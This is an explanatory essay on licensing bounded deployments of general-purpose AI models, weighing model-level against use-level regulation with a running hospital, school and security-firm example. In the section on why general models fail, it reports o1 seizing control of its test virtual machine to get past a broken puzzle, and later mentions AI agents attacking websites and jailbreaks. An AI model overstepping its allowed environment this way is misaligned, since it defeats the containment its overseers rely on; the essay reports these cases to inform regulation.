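# Licensing Bounded Deployments of General-Purpose AI Models

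## What a deployment licence for a general-purpose model would be

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many different tasks, including some that its developer never planned for. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, for example, can translate a letter, repair a spreadsheet formula, explain photosynthesis and write working code. Governments license drugs and nuclear plants before anyone may sell or run them, and several proposals would do something similar for AI. One form this could take is a deployment licence, which would let a company run a general-purpose model only for a use it has declared to a regulator, on conditions that the regulator can change or withdraw. The licence would restrict how the company uses the model without making the model itself less general.

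Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. In the main stage of training, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers to make the next guess slightly better. The model picks up abilities in this process without anyone writing them in. To guess the next word of a chemistry textbook well, for example, it has to learn some chemistry, even if the developer didn't intend it to. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

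Putting the model to work for somebody takes more than the weights. An operator writes standing instructions, connects tools (a search engine, a patient database, a terminal in which the model can execute code), decides who may log in, and sets up filters on what goes in and what comes out. That whole arrangement, with its users and its setting, is a deployment. The weights need not change at all from one deployment to the next. The same file on the same servers can answer a schoolchild and, a second later, a bank's engineer, and everything that differs between the two lies around the model. (Developers do sometimes retrain a copy for one customer, which produces new weights. The simple case, with a single unaltered file behind many deployments, is enough to raise the difficulties.)

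### The demand for stated limits

Some campaigners want a stricter rule than a deployment licence. Under this rule, which we call a bounded-operation requirement, nobody may build or run an AI system unless its developer can specify limits on what it does and demonstrate that they hold. One version comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at tasks in general. *Note 1* (starship006, 2024) lists the four safety conditions in ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, as no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit that keeps general intelligence below superhuman level. The note criticises the plan, fairly sharply on the ban on AIs improving AIs, but counts the condition on unbounded AI among the reasonable ones.

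ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained that condition in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an October 2024 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute. Bridge engineers calculate in advance how many cars a bridge can carry before it collapses, and the builders of a nuclear plant work out how it could fail and with what margins. Miotti wants AI developers likewise to be able to state, before deployment, what a system will and won't be able to do under given conditions. This is easy for some systems. A network trained only on cancer scans is not going to break into a computer, particularly if nobody connects it to anything that runs code. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and does nothing else.

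The written versions of the condition rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out how a developer might build one. The developer specifies the outcomes that would be unacceptable, breaks the claim that they will not happen into smaller claims about parts of the system, argues for each, and then looks for ways the parts could cause trouble together. The result is a tree of claims, to which the developer can attach probabilities. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, proposes that nobody should develop or deploy an AI system without a robust safety case about its "capabilities of concern". ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for governments, describes the safety case as "robust arguments for why the AI won't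 use the capabilities of concern".

Saying that a model won't use a dangerous capability is a weaker claim than saying that it doesn't have one. *Safety Cases* distinguishes arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that the safeguards around it would prevent one. The cancer scanner passes on inability alone. A general-purpose model with dangerous knowledge in its weights could pass only if the regulator accepts arguments about safeguards, which depend on where and how someone runs the model. ControlAI's rule also covers development, when there may be no deployment yet to safeguard.

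*Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis, defines bounded AI by its effects. A bounded AI can have large effects, but they stay inside a chosen domain of application and obey constraints that prevent serious damage there. Checking this requires asking how far the system's effects can go and whether people can interrupt them in time, both inside and outside the domain. The answers make up a specification, and the system counts as bounded if the specification is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The limits should be tighter outside the domain, since people have less control over what happens there.

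One of Mateusz's worked examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for candidate drugs and tests them on cells or on organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues. It has to understand the literature and design experiments. A trustworthy outside party, which could be a person or a conventional automated system, checks each experiment before it runs. The assistant must lack certain other abilities, such as a good model of human psychology and the computer engineering skills to copy itself elsewhere.

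Mateusz calls an AI unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its abilities that is low enough to rule out catastrophe. The definition depends on what people can show, so a model that would never hurt anyone is still unbounded if its developer cannot show this.

### Why a general-purpose model fails

To meet the requirement for a general-purpose model itself, a developer would have to give the regulator a list of what the model can do, and no such list exists. The form of AlphaFold's output largely limits what it can be used for, because a protein structure cannot be a phishing email. A general-purpose model produces text, which can be almost anything, including computer code and instructions for a person to follow. Developers cannot get the list from the training process either. They have scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past results that relate computing power to a model's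 overall performance. But as Miotti told the Future of Life Institute, these are empirical regularities, and they do not predict at what point a model will start to code at a given human level or to persuade people.

Testing the finished model is a good way to show that it has an ability. If it writes a working attack on a server, the testers know it can. A failure is much less informative, because it shows only that the model did not produce the attack with the prompts, tools and effort the testers used.

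Even under favourable conditions, testing a sample of requests cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent test requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so a clean run of 10,000 tests leaves open, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day would fail about 3,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, so it gives no bound on the failure rate when somebody is searching for a prompt that causes misbehaviour. Miotti went further and said that people keep discovering new abilities perhaps a year after a model's evaluation. He gave no data on how often this happens, but his argument requires only that a finite set of tests cannot rule it out.

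Another problem is that a model's abilities depend partly on its surroundings. Mateusz points out that a model can gain abilities when somebody builds it into a larger system, for example with software that lets it act in many steps as an agent. A model that could only describe an attack can carry it out once an operator gives it a terminal. Miotti gives the example of a test in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a computer security puzzle that was broken and could not be solved as intended. By Miotti's account, the model gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the puzzle, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It got past one of the testers' limits, though it did not leave the server.

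Some systems may also keep learning while in use. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* notes that current evaluations assume training ends before release, and that a system that keeps adapting could change until its original evaluations are no longer relevant.

A general model might still have demonstrable limits. Miotti thinks this is possible in principle, and suggested that a developer might guarantee that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked the chemistry out from other material. He also said that nobody had yet done this for general systems. Mateusz is more hopeful, partly because the models of early 2025 had such uneven abilities. For example, o1 could answer PhD-level questions but played tic-tac-toe badly. This is weak support because it describes particular models at one time. The unevenness may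 go away, as the post acknowledges, and developers would then have to shape abilities deliberately. For now, a developer who has to bound a general-purpose model itself will usually have nothing adequate to submit, so the requirement may come close to a ban in practice.

### Bounding the deployment instead

The alternative still requires stated limits, but applies them to the deployment instead of the model. The applicant states what the model is for, who will use it, with which tools and in what setting. This is the declared use. The applicant then shows that technical and organisational measures keep the deployment within the declared use. A deployment limited in this way is a bounded deployment, and this is what the regulator licenses.

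Mateusz gives a reason to think that licensing a bounded deployment could be coherent. The joint system's capabilities are what ultimately matter, and monitoring or restricted access can reduce them even when the model stays the same. However, the model must be too weak in the relevant respects to get around these measures, so the limits on a deployment always depend at least partly on the model inside it.

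ControlAI's White House submission already proposes parts of this scheme. It would require one licence for training a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, another for large data centres, and an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. Applicants for the application licence would declare their purposes and sectors, and applications substantially similar to existing ones would get automatic approval. ControlAI's brief for governments in general includes the same tier without the declaration of purpose. In both documents the application licence depends on a licence to train the model, whereas a pure deployment licence would not.

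A proposal for government's own use of AI is a closer match in form. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) argues that the US executive branch should need approval from Congress before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. In the text published by LawAI, a legal research organisation, the president would submit a specific description of the system, its guardrails, the authorised and prohibited uses, the authorised users, the oversight arrangements and the modifications allowed. Congress would then negotiate and vote. Approval would cover only that deployment, and the prohibition would still apply to every other system.

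The running example here is a company that files three applications for one general-purpose model, with identical weights in each. A hospital group wants help with prescribing, a school authority wants a tutor, and a security firm wants a tool that probes computer networks for weaknesses so their owners can fix them. The licences might look like this.

| | Prescribing assistant | School tutor | Security-testing tool |
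|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft prescriptions for a doctor to review | Explain and practise the school syllabus | Find weaknesses in clients' networks |
| Users | Doctors at named hospitals | Enrolled pupils and their teachers | Named staff of the firm |
| Tools | Patient records, a list of approved drugs | Course materials, no web access | A terminal, scanning software |
| Setting and checks | A doctor signs every prescription | Teachers can read all conversations | Only networks whose owners have agreed, with full logs |
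| Outside the licence | Issuing a prescription alone | Medical advice, writing attack code | Any other target |

In each column the regulator would be approving a specific arrangement of model, tools and users. The hospital's licence would not permit anyone to run the same weights as a tutor, and a change of tools or users would need a new review. The answers to Mateusz's four questions also differ between columns. A bad explanation of fractions does limited harm, and a teacher can correct it the next day. A wrong dose can kill, so safety depends almost entirely on the doctor's chance to stop it. The security tool falls in what Mateusz calls a high-risk domain, where the abilities that bring the benefit are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. For example, finding a hole in a network is the first step in both fixing it and breaking in.

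### What a rule can attach to

A government could also regulate the model itself. A model-level rule applies because of a model's abilities or training, regardless of its planned use. ControlAI's threshold for training licences works this way. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a later ControlAI essay, Leahy and Alfour also take this approach. They would prohibit superintelligence everywhere and regulate and monitor its precursors, including the AI systems now in circulation. In the example, such a rule would bind the company before it filed any of its three applications.

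The line between model and deployment is not always clear. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that argues for keeping full artificial general intelligence off limits, would still allow "oracles", systems that are smart and general but passive. Whether a system is passive can depend on its deployment as well as the model, because an operator can connect a model that only answers questions to tools that act on its answers.

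Rules can also apply to individual users. The hospital's licence may admit only doctors, but a government could separately vet people for access to sensitive abilities and bar anyone who abused them from every deployment at once. Developer-level rules apply to the company that builds advanced models, and might cover how it guards the weights or what it must report about models it runs only internally. The company would owe those duties even if it never applied for a licence. A government could use all of these kinds of rules together, and a condition that seems to belong in one kind may work better in another.

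Some risks in the three applications depend on the declared use. Only the prescribing assistant can show a doctor a wrong dose, and only the security tool comes with a terminal and a list of networks to attack. But all three use the same weights, with the same abilities, held by the same company. Anyone designing or judging a deployment licence therefore needs to work out which risks change with the declared use and which stay the same whether the model is meant to help a doctor, a pupil or a security tester.

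## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Many writers on AI policy think that governments should leave models alone and regulate what people do with them. One example is a 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Most people who hold this view don't want deployment licences, even though these also leave the model alone. They want ordinary law to punish whoever does harm with a model, and some of them think licensing is dangerous. Anyone designing a deployment licence can use some of their arguments but has to answer the others.

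### Harm depends on context

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a pen that will never write a blackmail letter, and the law doesn't require pen makers to try. Howard describes a model as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers, and says it affects nothing until somebody connects it to a system that can act. He concludes that developing a model cannot be harmful, and that regulation should begin when someone uses the model, especially in a high-risk field such as medicine.

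*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains why a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email might warn someone about a project deadline and ask them to click on a link. The text looks ordinary because the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, a model cannot distinguish an essay question set by a teacher from one asked by a curious adult. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

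Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this but added that developers can reasonably refuse all nudes anyway, because that burdens users much less than refusing all emails would. This seems to concede a good deal, since it implies that a model-level rule may be worth having even when the model lacks context, provided that wrongly refusing people does little harm. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied along these lines that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or deployment, and that blanket statements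 ruling out either are unhelpful.

The argument about context supports licensing deployments, because a licence for a declared use can take account of facts that the model's weights don't contain. The security firm can check whether a network's owner has agreed to a test, which the model inside its security-testing tool cannot do, and a regulator can make that check a condition of the licence.

### What use rules miss

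The best-known case for regulating models is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which came out shortly before Howard's essay. The essay began as a critical review of that paper. Two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote the paper about frontier models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that rules for sensitive sectors are valuable but will probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

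One reason is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Scaling laws don't predict them, and some abilities, such as unscrambling words, have improved suddenly, though the paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also keep finding abilities after release, as Miotti said. For instance, they discovered that language models solve many more problems when prompted to reason step by step. A rule written for hospitals and power stations does nothing about a dangerous ability that someone outside those sectors discovers.

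Safeguards are another weak point. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. Developers also have to guard against abilities they may not know about.

Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMa, whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Criminals and hostile governments with a copy are unlikely to follow rules about its use.

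Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to start during development. They say a deployment licence may not be enough on its own, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally, or with paid testers, well before the public sees them. Their licence would let a developer release a new model widely, much as a drug regulator lets a company sell a new drug. A licence for one declared use is narrower, so the objection applies to it more strongly. They also point out that governments already regulate some research. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs special certification before a test flight, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

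Howard called the argument about unexpected abilities a non sequitur, arguing that a model nobody uses can't hurt anyone. Events in 2026 make this hard to accept as a guide to policy. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that badly designed experiments at AI companies that summer led to cyberattacks on firms such as Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved. Howard could fairly answer that testing a model is using it, since a model has to be running and connected to something before it can attack a website. But then much of development also counts as use, and a regulator who waits for a product will miss that use.

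After Anthropic reported in October that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argued in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, and that governments should instead put guardrails around its use and consequences. They are probably right about guarantees, but rules on use might not have helped in these cases. Such rules normally bind a customer or an operator, and here there was only the developer.

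In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht makes a different objection to use rules. He observes that the system that makes a helpful tutor for children could also help a dangerous criminal. Both uses draw on general knowledge and an ability to explain things, which nobody can remove for the criminal and keep for the child. Decisions about such a system have to weigh benefits against harms, and Leicht thinks ordinary product law is bad at this, because a company that loses a lawsuit over one injury can't offset the loss against the benefit to the thousands of people its system helped.

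Licensing handles this trade-off somewhat better than lawsuits do. The regulator who reviews the school tutor can weigh better maths teaching against the risk of wrong answers before approving it. But no applicant will describe a criminal's use of the same abilities, so the regulator never considers that half of Leicht's trade-off.

### Rules with no purpose to aim at

The argument about context is that a model's maker can't control what happens later. A related argument is that lawmakers have very little to write rules about when they regulate general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) starts from older systems that each do one job, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. These systems all help somebody make a decision about a person, so they share certain risks, and one law about fairness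 and explanation can sensibly cover them. They are also easier to test, because the developer can hold back some past cases with known outcomes, run the system on them and count the errors.

General-purpose models can do this work too, but they also write children's stories, draft contracts and repair software. A story may be unsuitable for its readers, a contract may cite a case that doesn't exist, and a program may have a security hole. No single standard covers all three, and there is no set of held-back cases for a model with no particular job. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out whatever makes each use risky and rely on technical measurements, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The three applications in the running example would all have the same training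 compute, and a regulator couldn't use that figure to judge whether the prescribing assistant gets doses right.

Training compute has also proved an unreliable measure of danger. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which does better at many tasks when it has more time to work on an answer, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The computing power a model uses while answering doesn't count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

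Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. Wang and colleagues describe how this happened in Europe, where rules on genetically modified crops covered only plants altered by recombinant DNA techniques. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The new crops had similar commercial traits and may have carried equal or greater risks, but the rules didn't cover them.

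These objections are strong against using compute as the main measure of risk but weaker against model-level rules in general, and Wang and colleagues don't treat them as decisive. They would accept rules about the technology itself if rules about uses and outcomes are demonstrably impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits exceed its costs. Their leading candidates include catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, where a remedy after the event may come too late. Anderljung and colleagues worried about the same risks, so the two groups disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Both would regulate most uses of AI by sector, and they differ mainly on how much evidence a government should need before adding rules for the model.

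### Regulators who already know the field

Rules on uses can also draw on existing institutions. A medicines regulator knows which prescribing errors kill people, and a financial regulator knows what a misleading valuation looks like. An article in Tech Policy Press on use-based regulation gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patient data. Wang and colleagues argue that a single AI statute would tend to flatten the differences between fields such as copyright law and the control of biological weapons, which have their own doctrines and communities of experts.

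An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators cannot certify an AI system once and for all, because they would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes evaluating systems continuously in real conditions, much as governments oversee drivers and doctors. A deployment licence avoids part of this problem by fixing the tools and setting in advance. Regulators still could not foresee everything, which is a reason to let them change the licence later.

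But existing laws cover only the problems legislators had in mind when they wrote them. HIPAA, for example, protects a patient's data but doesn't regulate whether the dose is right. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the reliance on old laws to technical debt, the accumulation of quick fixes that makes each later change to a program harder. They want Congress to rework the government's approach to technology and create a new expert agency. In the running example, the hospital's application has an obvious reviewer and the school's has a plausible one, but it is much less clear who would review the security firm's, since its clients could be in any sector.

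A more basic objection is that the most severe risks aren't confined to one sector. The AI safety researcher Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that regulating a general-purpose model use by use can't keep up with the more extreme risks, because the model itself is their source. He also wanted rules for applications. Leicht raises a different worry about harms that build up across many products. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it, and a regulator examining each one separately would have approved them all. A regulator could likewise approve a thousand AI tutors for schools, each on good evidence, and never consider what happens to children who do all their learning with an AI tutor.

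Both sides like the idea of controlling the physical resources needed to make weapons, which would regulate neither models nor their ordinary uses. A biological weapon, for example, requires materials, equipment and a laboratory as well as information. Howard suggests securing places such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA, Wang and colleagues suggest screening orders for biological materials, and Anderljung and colleagues want companies that make DNA to check for dangerous sequences. Such controls would work even against someone with a stolen model or no model at all. However, they only help with dangers that depend on physical resources that can be controlled, and cyberattacks usually don't.

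### Large firms, small firms and open research

Howard mainly fears that licensing would concentrate power. If regulators insist on safety, companies will offer the public only narrow, controlled services, while people inside the companies keep the full model. Insiders can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. A newcomer would need a licensing board's permission to develop a competing model, and the board would attract intense lobbying. Howard thinks such a board might become the most powerful group in the world. Licensing would also obstruct researchers who share their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and its developer can't promise what that person will do.

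a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, agrees that rules on model development fall hardest on small developers. It invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the answer. Howard also has a version of the argument about lawsuits. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, Howard warned that if the law held makers of general-purpose tools liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools.

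Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge many of these drawbacks. They write that regulation can entrench established companies, that regulators without enough expertise may serve the industry, and that acting too early could freeze bad rules in place. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. This is a reasonable reply to those concerns, but it does less to answer Howard's worry about insiders, who would have the full model under any scheme that keeps the weights secure.

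Licensing deployments instead of models changes who bears the burden of compliance, and not obviously for the better. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that build frontier models, whereas a regime for uses could cover every hospital, bank and school that wants to run one. They illustrate the burden with HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to things such as jobs, loans and health care. The bill defined a decision so loosely that an employer might have needed the paperwork to post a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm selects who sees it, or to ask a language model for help with the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that businesses would respond by not adopting AI or by leaving every decision about it to senior managers, although new technologies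 usually spread through experiments by more junior employees.

HB 1709 was an unusually sweeping draft, and a short list of licensed uses would avoid the most unreasonable cases. Even so, one general-purpose model can have thousands of deployments, and reviewing each one separately is a lot of work for a regulator and for applicants, who are often much smaller than the company that built the model.

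### Watching everyone's use

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argued in 2024 that regulating AI by use sounds friendly to business but often reaches much further than regulating the technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, writing that to enforce such rules "you need to check on everyone's 'use' of everything", and that the natural result is universal surveillance. If the rules instead apply to the technology, he argued, the company that makes it can deal with them and everyone else is free.

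Dean Ball quoted both of them in a May 2024 essay, *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, and replied that they had confused two policies. One regulates each anticipated use of AI in places such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. The other, which Ball favours, regulates conduct. Under it, fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and lawmakers need only update the law where AI makes new crimes possible. Ball's example is the voice version of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT that OpenAI had demonstrated on the day of the essay. A researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and the model guessed his mood. The European Union's AI Act forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. The same feature might therefore be illegal there, even though a teacher may legally guess a pupil's mood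 from the pupil's face.

In a comment under the essay, Hammond accepted the distinction between conduct rules and use rules, and said that Ball had illustrated Hammond's own point, since the European approach to uses was too broad. Hammond seems right, because Ball successfully defends conduct rules against the charge of surveillance but does not answer Mowshowitz's objection to use rules. A deployment licence is a use rule, and Ball's defence does not cover it because the arrangement has to be approved before anyone has done anything wrong.

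The amount of monitoring depends on which uses need a licence. In the running example, teachers can read every conversation with the tutor, and the security firm keeps full logs. This is hardly controversial for the security tool, but a pupil who asks the tutor about trouble at home may not want teachers to read the conversation. If every use needed a licence, Mowshowitz's prediction would be about right. If only a list of risky uses needed one, most people could use AI unobserved, but the regulator would still have to notice when an unlicensed chatbot began advising doctors on doses.

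Model-level rules also have a surveillance problem. Howard argues that to control training, governments would have to control chips, and quotes the researcher Yo Shavit's warning that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing people's personal computers. Howard imagines volunteers training a large model together on gaming machines. But he also estimates that GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million to train, which suggests that a regulator would have a limited number of places to look, at least for the most expensive models. Mowshowitz's picture requires the weights to stay with the company that made them.

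### From liability to a licence

Most of these writers would let people use AI first and punish harm afterwards. a16z compares AI to a hammer, arguing that the law prosecutes whoever hits someone with one rather than regulating how hammers are made. Howard says that most regulation works through liability. A deployment licence also regulates uses, but more strictly, since the hospital would need permission before any doctor could log in.

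There are still decent reasons to require permission. Courts usually limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, and Wang and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses. Suppose a hospital retrains the model and a software firm builds it into a prescribing system, which then recommends a fatal dose. A court would have to work out whose changes caused the error, and the parts may no longer be separable. Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy". The essay *Responsibility follows control* suggests dividing it by who made the relevant choices, so that developers answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. A licence application could help a court do this by recording in advance who controlled what.

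Even Howard would require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would require safety checks and audits before certain kinds of connection. For those kinds, his proposal is close to a deployment licence.

The arguments about context and purpose therefore support a deployment licence, because a regulator can learn about users, tools and likely harms from a declared use but not from the weights. The argument from existing expertise supports a licence where a competent regulator exists, as one does for prescribing. The objections raised by Anderljung and colleagues, Harris and Leicht are reasons to add other rules, not to refuse the hospital its licence, because a model's hidden abilities and the possibility that someone steals it are the same whether or not the hospital applies.

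The objections to prior approval apply to any licence, and some are stronger against this one. Licensing uses creates more applicants than licensing models and invites more monitoring of ordinary people. It also deliberately restricts access to the full model, which Howard feared would be a side effect of model licensing. A bounded deployment is a narrow service built on the full model, so doctors, pupils and security testers would each get only the service approved for them, while the company that built the model kept access to all of it.

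## Declaring the permitted use and its limits

An applicant's declaration of use should be precise enough for an inspector to decide whether the licence allowed any particular thing the system did. "Helping doctors with prescriptions" is too vague because it leaves open whether the system may suggest a drug that the doctor hadn't considered, whether a nurse may use it, and whether it may send a prescription straight to the pharmacy.

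Utah already asks companies for something similar. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, explains that the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Applicants use the office's form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, to describe whom the product serves, which vulnerable groups could use it, and what evidence suggests it works. They also propose the results that would let a pilot move to its next phase, and a way to move it back if performance falls. These are good questions, but none directly covers the information the system may take in, the tools it may use, or the model it runs on. Laws on medical devices, automated vehicles and AI in Europe cover most of what is missing.

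### Purpose, and who answers when it changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device only if its intended use is medical, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Federal regulation defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. If a company labels a chatbot a wellness companion and then advertises that it adjusts insulin doses, the FDA can treat it as a medical device despite the label. A regulator of AI deployments would want the same power, because otherwise an applicant could declare one use and market the model for another.

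Device makers also state their indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients the device is for. Much of the prescribing assistant's safety would depend on this statement. A system that drafts good prescriptions for most adults with high blood pressure could be dangerous for pregnant women, since some common blood-pressure drugs harm the fetus.

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes them in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Many of the Act's duties depend on the intended purpose, because certain purposes are listed as high-risk. The list includes evaluating pupils' learning outcomes, for example, but not explaining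 fractions to a pupil.

If the school authority adopts the tutor for homework help and later uses it to mark exams, its legal role changes. It began as a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. Because marking exams is a high-risk purpose, the authority becomes the provider and takes on duties that include risk management, documentation and an assessment before use. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

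This is partly fair, since the school authority's decision created the risk. But it also rewards the original company for declaring a narrow purpose and forbidding everything else, and it can leave the authority with duties it has little ability to carry out, because it didn't train the model and probably can't examine it.

Utah may divide responsibility differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft bill on clinical AI that the state's AI office published in November 2026. For systems that act before a clinician reviews the output, the draft would treat the developer as a healthcare provider, along with anyone else with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any of them. A hospital that reconfigured such a system might therefore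 become liable, and the developer would remain liable too. That seems a better model for a deployment licence, because the people who choose the use and the people who understand the model usually work for different organisations.

### Why Europe's first draft had trouble with general-purpose systems

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it almost entirely on intended purpose. A system's intended purpose helped determine whether it was high-risk, and therefore which safety requirements applied. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, a working paper written while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, Boine and Rolnick (2023) argue that the Commission had older software in mind. Their example is COMPAS, which some American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It did one job, using a handful of facts such as age and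 number of earlier arrests, so asking for its intended purpose made sense.

GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal, and had no intended purpose, so the draft gave regulators no good way to classify it. If OpenAI named no high-risk purpose, the strictest duties wouldn't apply to OpenAI. A company that later built GPT-3 into a recruitment tool would have those duties, although it had no control over how OpenAI had trained the model. Making OpenAI responsible for every high-risk purpose anyone might find would have been just as unworkable.

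European policymakers must have started work on provisions for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT became available in November 2022, because the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a version containing them on 6 December, less than a week after the release. Boine and Rolnick simplify slightly when they write that policymakers saw the gap after the release and then added provisions on these systems and the models underneath them. The European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models in June 2023. Boine and Rolnick compare the Council's and Parliament's additions to fitting "a square peg into a round hole", because the rest of the text still focused on end uses.

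The EU's 2024 AI Act keeps both parts. Intended purpose governs high-risk systems, while providers of general-purpose models have separate duties that don't depend on a declared purpose. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 for most of the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an applicant should check the current text before relying on either set of dates.

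### Conditions of operation

A regulator can't tell from a system's purpose alone when it should stop working. Engineers of automated vehicles deal with this by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function. The standard definition, from the engineering association SAE International, includes geography, time of day, weather and the type of road. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city when there is no snow. To put driverless cars on public roads in California, a manufacturer must state the domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. If conditions fall outside the domain during a trip, a highly automated car has to bring itself to a safe state, for example by pulling over.

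The prescribing assistant's operating conditions include the information it receives. The declaration could require an adult patient, a complete list of current drugs and a kidney test from the past 90 days, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body. If the kidney test is missing, the assistant should leave the case to the doctor instead of estimating a dose.

Fixing the inputs also makes a deployment easier to test, as with a task-specific system, because evaluators know the range of cases it will handle. The regulator should test the deployment on cases from that range rather than rely on benchmark scores, which Wang and colleagues warn are often a poor guide to how a general-purpose model performs on real tasks.

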